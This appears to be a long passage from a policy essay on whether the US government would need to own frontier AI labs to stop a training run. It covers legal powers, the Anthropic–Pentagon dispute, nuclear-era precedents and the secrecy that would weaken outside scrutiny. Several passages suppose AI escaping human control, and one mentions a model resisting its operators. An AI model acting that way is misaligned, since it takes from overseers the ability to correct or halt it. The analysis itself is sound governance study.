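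Ordering a lab to pause is a smaller step than taking it over, and the steel case doesn't directly forbid it. But Jackson's reasoning applies to both, because either way a president would be giving orders to a private business without a law authorizing them. A forced takeover would almost certainly need an act of Congress (and compensation). The same Congress could instead pass a law allowing officials to halt a training run, which weakens the argument that only ownership lets a government stop AI.

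Ownership has one legal advantage. A private lab can ask a judge to suspend an order, and judges sometimes agree within days, while a government-owned lab can hardly sue its owner. How much this matters depends on how long the halt has to last. Truman's government held the mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days without any ruling. When an order carries criminal penalties, a company usually obeys first and argues afterwards. An order on weak legal ground might therefore stop a training run for a few weeks, unless a judge stepped in sooner, but a year-long halt would need a proper statute.

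### Subpoenas and requests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel evidence from a lab the government doesn't own. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had begun an investigation that summer and was said to want documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. If a company refuses, a federal judge may order it to comply.

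These tools are stronger than METR's arrangement with Anthropic, since the lab can't end the investigation by withdrawing its consent. But they are slow, and the commission has to know what to ask for. It also has to be investigating an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A lab that told its customers the truth while its private research accelerated out of control would fit these categories very poorly.

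The FTC has made companies destroy AI systems. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures, because it had misled users about how it used the technology. So the commission can end up controlling what a company does with a model internally, but in that case it acted after the algorithms were built, and because of how the company had treated its users.

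The only reported attempt to halt a line of AI research came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Digg relayed the story in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The labs had told the government about the weaknesses their models had found.

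On 5 December the two companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause. Either may have slowed down without saying so, but outsiders could not tell.

In June, Anthropic switched off a product used by hundreds of millions of people within hours of a legal order it thought was wrong. But when the government made a request about research, both labs chose how much of it to accept. The government may have had nothing stronger to use than a request, because its older powers over cryptography mostly concern what people publish, patent or export. In 1978 it imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but did not try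 to stop him from thinking about ciphers. It withdrew the order within months after protests.

There was also a reasonable argument for refusing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

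### Control without ownership

Some people who study AI policy expect "soft nationalization", in which the government gains increasing control over a private lab through contracts, access rules and security law, without owning it. They expect officials to add one form of control after another as new worries arise, and think ownership will rarely be necessary.

The Cairo Review describes a path with four stages. In the first, the government monitors the labs through reporting, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. In the second, labs need permission for some activities, and officials get access to frontier training runs, restrict who may use the riskiest abilities and have a say over the release of model weights. In the third, labs and the state work closely together, with classified projects and secure sites, and the government directs some of the labs' computing capacity.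 The fourth is outright nationalization, which happens only if the government is dissatisfied with the earlier stages or a crisis overtakes them.

The Cairo Review describes four kinds of event that could push Washington further toward nationalization. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold, for instance in hacking or in doing AI research by itself. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models. A Chinese breakthrough might frighten the government. Or officials might learn too late about a large training run or a jump in ability. This last case is the gap between knowledge and authority that worries supporters of a merger. If it's a trigger for nationalization, labs that want to stay private have a selfish reason to let inspectors in.

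Events since June fit the early stages fairly well. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no order. The June executive order still describes early access as voluntary, but when a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In February, Rozenshtein had quoted the former judge James Baker describing the same effect, in which a power that might exist can be enough to get results without anyone using it.

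Most of this controls who may use a model, and a lab caught in a feedback loop might not care much about that. Only the third stage clearly goes further, because an agency that directs part of a lab's computing capacity could, in principle, refuse to let the lab use it for training, without holding shares or board seats. The United States has not reached that stage, and the cryptography request suggests that officials still have to ask when they want research to stop.

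Supporters of the thesis may also underestimate how abruptly a frightened government could act. They cite the cost of the labs and the legal difficulty of seizing them, which are real obstacles for a government with ordinary worries. But a government that believed superintelligence was a few months away might take ownership anyway, or control the labs so tightly that it effectively owned them.

Another drawback of control by threat is that nobody knows the rules. Just Security warns that without broader regulation, the department may have only one-off private directives, which leave the industry and the public guessing about the danger. An official with that much discretion can use it against a company for reasons unrelated to safety, or choose never to use it.

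### What would settle the question

No court ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic had complied and negotiated, so neither the government nor the next lab knows whether a lab can legally refuse such an order.

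Even a ruling for the government would have covered only access by foreigners. A more useful test case would be one in which the government ordered a lab to pause a training run, and the lab complied under protest and immediately challenged the order in court. If a judge upheld the order under the Defense Production Act or another existing law, supporters of ownership would lose much of their argument that a government must own a lab to be able to stop it. If the judge suspended the order within a week, they would have a good example of what they fear, but the obvious response would still be a better statute rather than ownership.

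There is plenty of support for clear rules on shutting down AI models. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* argues that Congress should settle who may shut a model down. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one. Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

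A law that covered only "deployments" could miss internal use, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would. The statute would have to set a trigger for a pause, name who decides, cover training runs and internal use, and give the lab a quick hearing before a judge while the run stays paused.

It should also allow measures milder than a full stop, because officials who have no other option will hesitate to use it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government lacks proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. If a lab's research were speeding up, a regulator might limit the number of chips that AI agents may use for experiments, or let the current run finish but bar the lab from using the new model in its research until outside tests were complete.

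A government could pass a statute and win in court without knowing whether a halt would work in practice. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, other models took up most of the computing power this freed. An inspector would have to confirm that the chips had gone idle or moved to permitted work, and that the lab hadn't restarted the run at a rented data centre. Congress could test whether inspectors can do this by requiring a one-day pause on an unannounced date. Labs save copies of a model throughout training so that they can resume after a breakdown, so they would lose little more than a day's computing. If the drill showed that inspectors couldn't tell by evening whether the run had stopped, a change of owner would not by itself fix the problem.

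## Would a state with a military stake be willing to stop?

A government that has the legal power to stop a training run, and inspectors who can confirm that it has stopped, may still choose to let it continue. Armed forces and spy agencies want better AI than their rivals have. If a lab's research doubled in speed, a safety regulator might see a feedback loop, while a defence ministry might see a growing lead over China. Under public ownership, the ministry would probably have a say in whether to stop the work.

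A military stake could raise the risk that officials accept before stopping a run. Suppose continuing brings a gain *G* if the run goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster, and the chance of disaster is *p*. On average, stopping is better once *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). To use invented numbers, if the gain is 5 and the loss is 95, officials should stop when the chance of disaster passes 5%. If staying ahead of a rival adds 20 to the gain, officials with the same evidence will continue until the chance reaches about 21%.

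Supporters of government control reply that companies have this problem too, since revenue and market share also add to *G*. A government can also shrink the extra 20 in a way no company can, because much of it comes from fear that a rival will get ahead. If China also agreed to stop, and American inspectors could verify it, most of the military reason to continue would disappear. But a government has to want such an agreement, and it can sign one without owning its labs if it has laws that make them comply.

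### Two limits on military use

The US military's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of what it wants from a frontier lab. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

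In autumn 2025 the US defence department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 he met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth added that the department had other suppliers, and that they would never hold a veto over it.

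He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the two limits. The threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, though not because it objected to military work. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its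 own deal with the department. The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The designation's legal effect was narrower than Hegseth had announced. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

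### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in a 2010 law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Anthropic can't alter or switch off the copies of Claude that the department runs, or see what it asks them. The two limits were only terms in a contract.

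The second designation rested on a broader law from 2018. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length, the judges read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, even with good intentions. They thought this covered Anthropic because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They also held that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain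 risk* (2026).

Both rulings stand for now, because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

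The department has a respectable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Most people would rather have an elected government than a software company decide how the army fights, and Amodei himself said that military decisions belong to the department. The dispute was also about how to use a finished model, so a department that wants to decide for itself how to use Claude might still stop a training run that frightened it.

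Even so, the episode should worry anyone counting on a military owner to be cautious. A supplier told the department that its product wasn't reliable enough for a task. The defence secretary called the concern understandable, then punished the supplier for not backing down. At a state-owned lab, Amodei would have been an employee, and Hegseth or another minister could have replaced him. But OpenAI's deal shows that one private lab's refusal achieves little when a competitor is ready to step in.

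The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also cause trouble for a private lab that wanted to slow down. The majority wrote that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", so it expects a steady supply of new versions. Pausing training would interrupt that supply. No court has said that a pause would make a lab a supply-chain risk, but the majority's test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A lab with large military contracts might want legal advice before pausing.

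Judges may be slow to help, particularly in wartime. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

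While the department was removing Claude from its systems, one of its agencies was reportedly using a more powerful Anthropic model. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a June report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency. In August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, reported that the agency was secretly testing Mythos on Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Both are second-hand accounts of secret work, and the August one is weaker.

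The agency also learned what Mythos could do to American networks. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) quotes the agency's chief as saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official could take this as a reason to slow down until those systems were safer, or could conclude that a rival's systems were just as weak and want the next model as soon as possible.

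In September, the head of China's Ministry of State Security cited Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Still, a security service that sees American models this way has a strong argument for spending more on Chinese ones.

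A hacking tool is worth more to a spy agency when nobody else has it. This helps explain how a government can be quick to restrict access to one model and still be reluctant to stop the training of the next. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models in June, it gave up nothing that American agencies wanted for themselves.

The best evidence that a state with a military stake would be willing to stop is the agency's December request for a pause in cryptography research, apparently made because the results threatened codes that the government relies on. Security officials may be willing to stop research that endangers their own secrets. A general speed-up in AI research would also endanger those secrets, but it would have large potential benefits too, and the request is little evidence of how officials would weigh the danger against the benefits.

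### What a longer lead would buy

A government that is far ahead of its rivals can pause without being overtaken. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this argument in a 2024 Forethought essay on a single Western project. They care most about a pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research would be most useful and a lab in a close race would be least willing to wait. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and so allow that pause, or it could shorten the lead, depending on how China responds.

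Suppose American labs are 24 months from some dangerous level of ability and Chinese labs are 31 months from it. A merger could change those times in several ways:

| After the merger | US arrives | China arrives | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country speeds up | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Only the US goes 20% faster | 20 months | 31 months | 11 months |
| Both go 20% faster | 20 months | 25.8 months | 5.8 months |
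| Only China goes 20% faster | 24 months | 25.8 months | 1.8 months |

If both countries speed up equally, the American lead gets shorter because China needs less time to catch up. The last row is possible if bureaucracy and the loss of competition cancel out the benefit of pooled chips, while China merges its own labs out of fear. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Theft of the project's models could also wipe out most of the lead at once. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that centralizing would probably intensify the race with China.

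A merger would remove the race between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competitors also have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research.

A long lead helps only if the government is willing to use it to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if politicians justify a merger as the way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a longer lead. A president who had told voters for years that the country was in a race would have to explain why it was pausing. The project might therefore use none of the 11 months in the second row of the table.

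Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe where this could end. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects the current course of AI development to end in human extinction unless governments change it. In their "US National Project" scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development worldwide. They compare this with three alternatives: private development under light regulation, much as today; a world in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage; and an internationally agreed halt. They rate the risks as follows:

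| Scenario | AI escapes control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs, light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Barnett and Scher openly favour the halt, and these ratings are their own judgement. They rate a national project no better than today's private labs on the danger that AI escapes human control, which is the main reason for wanting a way to stop AI development. They rate it better on misuse, because fewer people would get hold of the models.

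Barnett and Scher write that, to succeed, such a project must, among other things, turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. A project with that aim fails by its own standard if it stops early, so its managers are under pressure to explain away bad results. Barnett and Scher leave open how it could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

Their preferred alternative is an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls that would let countries halt AI development together once they had the political will. Governments could start building it before they agreed that a halt was necessary. Much of it would consist of chip monitoring, which doesn't depend on who owns the labs.

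The sabotage scenario suggests that military rivalry can sometimes slow AI down, because each side has a reason to stop the other. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable. The arrangement works only while each country can see the other's progress and interfere with it, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

### State programmes that kept going

Governments have already had to decide whether to stop dangerous programmes they owned. In these cases the same institution had both the evidence and the authority to stop them, as it would after a merger.

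The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late November 1944 an American intelligence mission searched the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany was not close to completing a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, learned of the finding and wanted more evidence. By the end of April 1945 the mission had found the unfinished German reactor and captured several of the scientists. Germany surrendered on 8 May. The project tested its first bomb ten weeks later, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

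Very few people at Los Alamos knew about the Strasbourg papers. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist there, heard late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he resigned. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason, and he later recalled that he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why. Even if everyone had heard the news, it might not have stopped the project. In September 1944, before the search in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using the bomb against Japan, so they had another reason to continue.

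The decision on the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel, because the government's own experts advised against building it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether to respond with a crash programme to build this far more powerful weapon. All eight members present opposed the programme. Six thought the United States should never make the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to promise not to build it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke its promise.

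The US Atomic Energy Commission owned the laboratories, and its advisers understood the physics as well as anyone. Three of the five commissioners also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when the officials said yes, he decided to go ahead. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, without having tried the agreement not to develop such weapons that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

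Truman's fear had some basis. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and in 1953 they tested a weapon that got part of its power from fusion. His advisers' case was also moral and strategic, whereas the staff of an AI lab might have evidence that the project could destroy its owners. But the case shows that a government with full ownership, excellent technical advice and a proposal for a verifiable agreement can still reject the advice and the proposal in a few minutes because a rival might get there first. It also shows the limits of making work hard to restart, as a design like Hastings-Woodhouse's would. The crash programme had not begun in January 1950, so Truman could have prevented it by doing nothing.

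The Atomic Energy Commission's record on civilian reactors shows that a state owner can resist bad news even without a military reason. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors put the figure as high as 45,000, but the commission did not release it until 1973, when it faced a legal challenge. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core of a model reactor as planned. Scientists at the commission's own laboratories had doubts about the cooling systems, many of which became public only when outside critics questioned the scientists at hearings that began in 1972. The commission tightened its rules at the end of 1973, the year before Congress split it up.

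### Why Nixon could stop

In one case a US president did stop a weapons programme. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Scientific advisers had recommended ending the programme, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the option of using the weapons.

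Nixon stopped and Truman didn't, but better advice can't explain the difference, because Truman's advisers were at least as distinguished as Nixon's and just as clear. Ownership can't explain it either, since both programmes belonged to the state. Nixon also had a rival, because the Soviet Union had biological weapons too.

The biggest difference was that Nixon gave up very little. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and nuclear or conventional weapons covered every plausible use it had for germs. Germs also act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that released them. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested germ weapons could work across very large areas, but this was partly a reason to stop, because a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries more than it helped a superpower. Melvin Laird, the defence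 secretary, had asked for the review and supported ending the offensive programme, so Nixon did not have to overrule his whole defence establishment.

The military gain *G* in the earlier formula was close to zero whatever the Soviet Union did, so Nixon could act first and negotiate later. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. This was a serious breach, but the United States still had a deterrent. Truman believed it would not have had one if only the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs.

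On this comparison, frontier AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb. Armed forces have no substitute for it, and many officials expect the country that leads in AI to lead in everything else. Reports about Mythos suggest that AI already brings military gains. A president who heard that a state-owned lab had doubled its research speed would probably ask whether China could do the same.

Two things could make the decision more like Nixon's. A verified agreement with China would reduce the gain from continuing, as Fermi and Rabi hoped a pledge would. Or military leaders might begin to see self-improving AI as they saw germs, as something that could harm the side that released it. Commanders dislike weapons they can't control, so evidence that a model had resisted its operators might persuade them more than a graph of research speed. The February dispute is not encouraging, but Hegseth had only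 Anthropic's word that Claude was unreliable for autonomous weapons, and he was asking for permission to use it, not announcing that he would.

Even after Nixon ordered agencies to destroy their toxin stocks, a CIA official kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. A Senate committee revealed this in 1975.

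## What outside scrutiny would be lost?

The public learned about the CIA's toxin only because a Senate committee was investigating the agency. A state-owned lab would need outsiders like that committee, because its managers could also miss or hide things. Private labs already have several kinds of outside critics, and a merger would weaken some of them much more than others.

### Who checks a private lab now

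Rival labs have the skill to judge a frontier model and a commercial reason to point out its faults. They also provide a comparison, as they did in METR's study of Anthropic. Independent researchers can test anything the labs sell. Journalists persuade insiders to talk, and lawsuits put documents on the public record, as Anthropic's case against the Department of War did. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Former employees such as Aschenbrenner and former directors such as Toner have described what they saw.

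These critics rarely see the experiment logs. Stix and colleagues point out that outside researchers know least about the models that companies use only internally, and expect many of the same worries to remain if companies merge with government projects. Outsiders therefore stand to lose less evidence of acceleration from a merger than you might expect from the number of critics.

| Who checks | Full ownership | Joint project | State shares and board seats |
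|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labs | None at home, if the state takes them all | Few, if the project gets the best chips first | Still there, though a shared owner may not want them to criticise each other |
| Journalists | Sources risk prison for sharing classified results | The same risk for sources with clearances | Little change |
| Courts | The state has special defences | The state can withhold evidence, and contractors share some of its defences | Little change |
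| Shareholders | None | The partner companies' shareholders, who learn little about secret work | Still there, alongside the state |
| Independent researchers | Can test only what the state releases | Can test only what the partners release | Little change |
| Departing staff | Must clear what they write with officials | The same, if they held clearances | Company confidentiality agreements, as now |

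### How AI research could become secret

The executive order that governs most classification covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it, so it usually doesn't cover a private lab's logs. If the government bought the lab, officials could classify the logs without a new law. They could also classify a contractor's work on a joint project. Adding a few government directors to a private lab's board would not bring the company's records under the order.

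The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. But Aftergood (2011), who studied secrecy policy under President Obama, found the order's principles too broad to tell officials clearly what to classify, which leaves room for bureaucratic self-interest. An official could sincerely believe that publishing a graph of research speed would help China, and also be glad that nobody would see it.

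Congress could go further and copy its nuclear secrecy law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, explains that such information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone with no connection to the government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses a similar approach to AI, in which agencies could classify research done outside government, as long as the scheme conformed to the law.

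A rule like this would restrict journalists and independent researchers as well as the project's staff. In 1979 the government used the nuclear law to get a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article, drawn from public sources, on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar material.

An early draft of the 1946 law would have left basic science open and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist, the two were hard to separate, and the final version controlled both. AI has the same problem, because evidence that research is speeding up often reveals how to speed it up. Anthropic redacted METR's study for this reason. A merged project would therefore have a good reason to classify the evidence that outsiders most need.

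### Clearances and lawsuits

Staff on a secret project need security clearances. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate each person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The Atomic Energy Commission used similar grounds in 1954 when it refused to restore J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, and the original charges against him had included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Courts now rarely review the reasons for denying a clearance, so a scientist who argued for halting a training run could lose their clearance and their access to the evidence, with little chance of getting either back.

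Whistleblower law protects federal staff who take classified evidence to an inspector general or, through set channels, to Congress, but not those who give it to a newspaper. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, people who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor could argue that any disclosure to a newspaper meets that test, because foreign governments can read the story.

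Companies also try to silence people. Former OpenAI staff once risked losing their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company, which dropped those terms in 2024 after journalists exposed them. Some people will give up money to speak, but far fewer will speak if government secrecy laws could send them to prison.

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence claims, but not to claims about decisions that involve policy judgement. In the 1980s, federal courts rejected a claim by Navajo uranium miners on that ground. The government had studied the miners' health without adequately warning them or requiring mine owners to ventilate the mines, and at least several hundred miners died of lung cancer. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990. A government decision to continue a training run would probably count as policy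 judgement too.

The government can also withhold evidence that it says would reveal state secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force keep its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians, because the plane had been testing secret equipment. The report, which became public decades later, contained evidence of poor maintenance and little about the equipment.

### Why a closed project may see less

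Losing outside critics also makes it harder for the project to judge whether AI is accelerating. The signs are ambiguous, as METR and Anthropic both found. Managers could dismiss a real feedback loop as a quirk of the benchmarks, or make the opposite mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project's own reviewers would catch such a mistake 60% of the time, and four outside groups with the same data would each catch it 30% of the time. If they worked independently, the mistake would survive about 10% of the time (0.4 × 0.7⁴), compared with 40% without the outsiders. The real improvement would be smaller because experts often share assumptions, though they are more likely to do so when everyone who can see the data works for the same project.

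German physicists made a mistake of this kind during the Second World War when they relied on faulty measurements and ruled out graphite as a material to slow neutrons in a reactor. American scientists had found that graphite would work well, but in 1940 they chose not to publish. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough for their key experiments. Quist suggests that their weapons programme might have gone differently if they had seen the American results. The secrecy helped the Allies, but a closed AI project could make the same kind of mistake with nobody to correct it.

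Secrecy can also prevent colleagues from correcting each other. People on the Manhattan Project could learn only what they needed for their own jobs. Quist reports that this rule significantly delayed the work at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In an AI project, a team that noticed a model behaving strangely might not know that another team had just changed the model's training.

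A merger of all the leading labs would make outside expertise scarcer. Forethought argues that fewer people would have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a central project might monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which could amount to a ban on it elsewhere. Outsiders would then know less and less about the systems they were judging.

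### Secrecy to avoid a lawsuit

American officials have used nuclear secrecy to protect themselves. In 1994, President Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which investigated experiments conducted during the Cold War. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) identified nearly 4,000 that the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. It found that officials kept information secret because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and public misunderstanding that might endanger their programmes. In a few cases, this secrecy prevented the subjects or their families from seeking redress.

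*The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the committee's report, describes what happened to a document about injecting two people with plutonium. In December 1946, a medical official recommended releasing it, arguing that the existing rules allowed this. Two months later, a declassification officer at the new Atomic Energy Commission refused. The officer found no statement that the patients had consented and warned of a "devastating lawsuit". That summer, the directors of two divisions at a government laboratory thought releasing the document would not harm the national interest, but the commission still withheld it.

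In 1950, scientists wrote a fuller report on the plutonium injections. Its data and analysis became the basis for widely used safety procedures for plutonium workers, but the public could not get the report until 1971. Many of those workers therefore relied on rules based on evidence that outside scientists could not examine.

Deseret News' *fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 commission memo that told staff to classify documents about human experiments if they might turn public opinion against the commission or lead to lawsuits. It also reports that officials kept some Cold War tests secret because they feared "having tests halted". Managers of a state-owned AI lab could have the same motive for hiding evidence of acceleration.

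According to the *ACHRE Report*, the commission's officials publicly stated a policy of using secrecy only to protect national security, but privately used it to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. They also kept unclassified information from the press by asking people not to discuss it, so a rule against misusing classification would not have been enough to prevent the concealment.

But the committee also found that after about 1950, officials rarely classified the existence of a human experiment, and researchers published many of the experiments in medical journals. It found that most of the known experiments used small tracer doses that were unlikely to have harmed adults.

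### The committee that knew the secrets

The 1946 Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could issue subpoenas and hire its own experts.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It had about 20 staff at a time when most committees could have only ten, and it insisted on seeing information while decisions were still pending. From 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission had to wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country, so that Congress could object. When the commission's chairman, Lewis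 Strauss, withheld information in the 1950s, committee members fought him until he declined a second term.

The committee also had an excellent record on leaks, according to Warner's *The Watchdog Committee Question*, a classified CIA paper from the 1960s. A legislature can therefore oversee a secret programme closely without leaking its secrets.

But the committee was much better at getting information than at questioning the programme's direction. Its members were committed to developing nuclear power, and from late 1949 they pressed the more cautious commission to expand. One scholar credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, which the commission's own advisers had opposed. A similar committee for AI might see every experiment log and still urge the lab to go faster.

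The rest of Congress knew much less. Stuart Symington, a senior member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, did not know how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Members of Congress outside the Joint Committee mostly followed its lead. In 1956, Eugene McCarthy, then a representative, had proposed rotating the committee's House members so that more people would learn about the subject.

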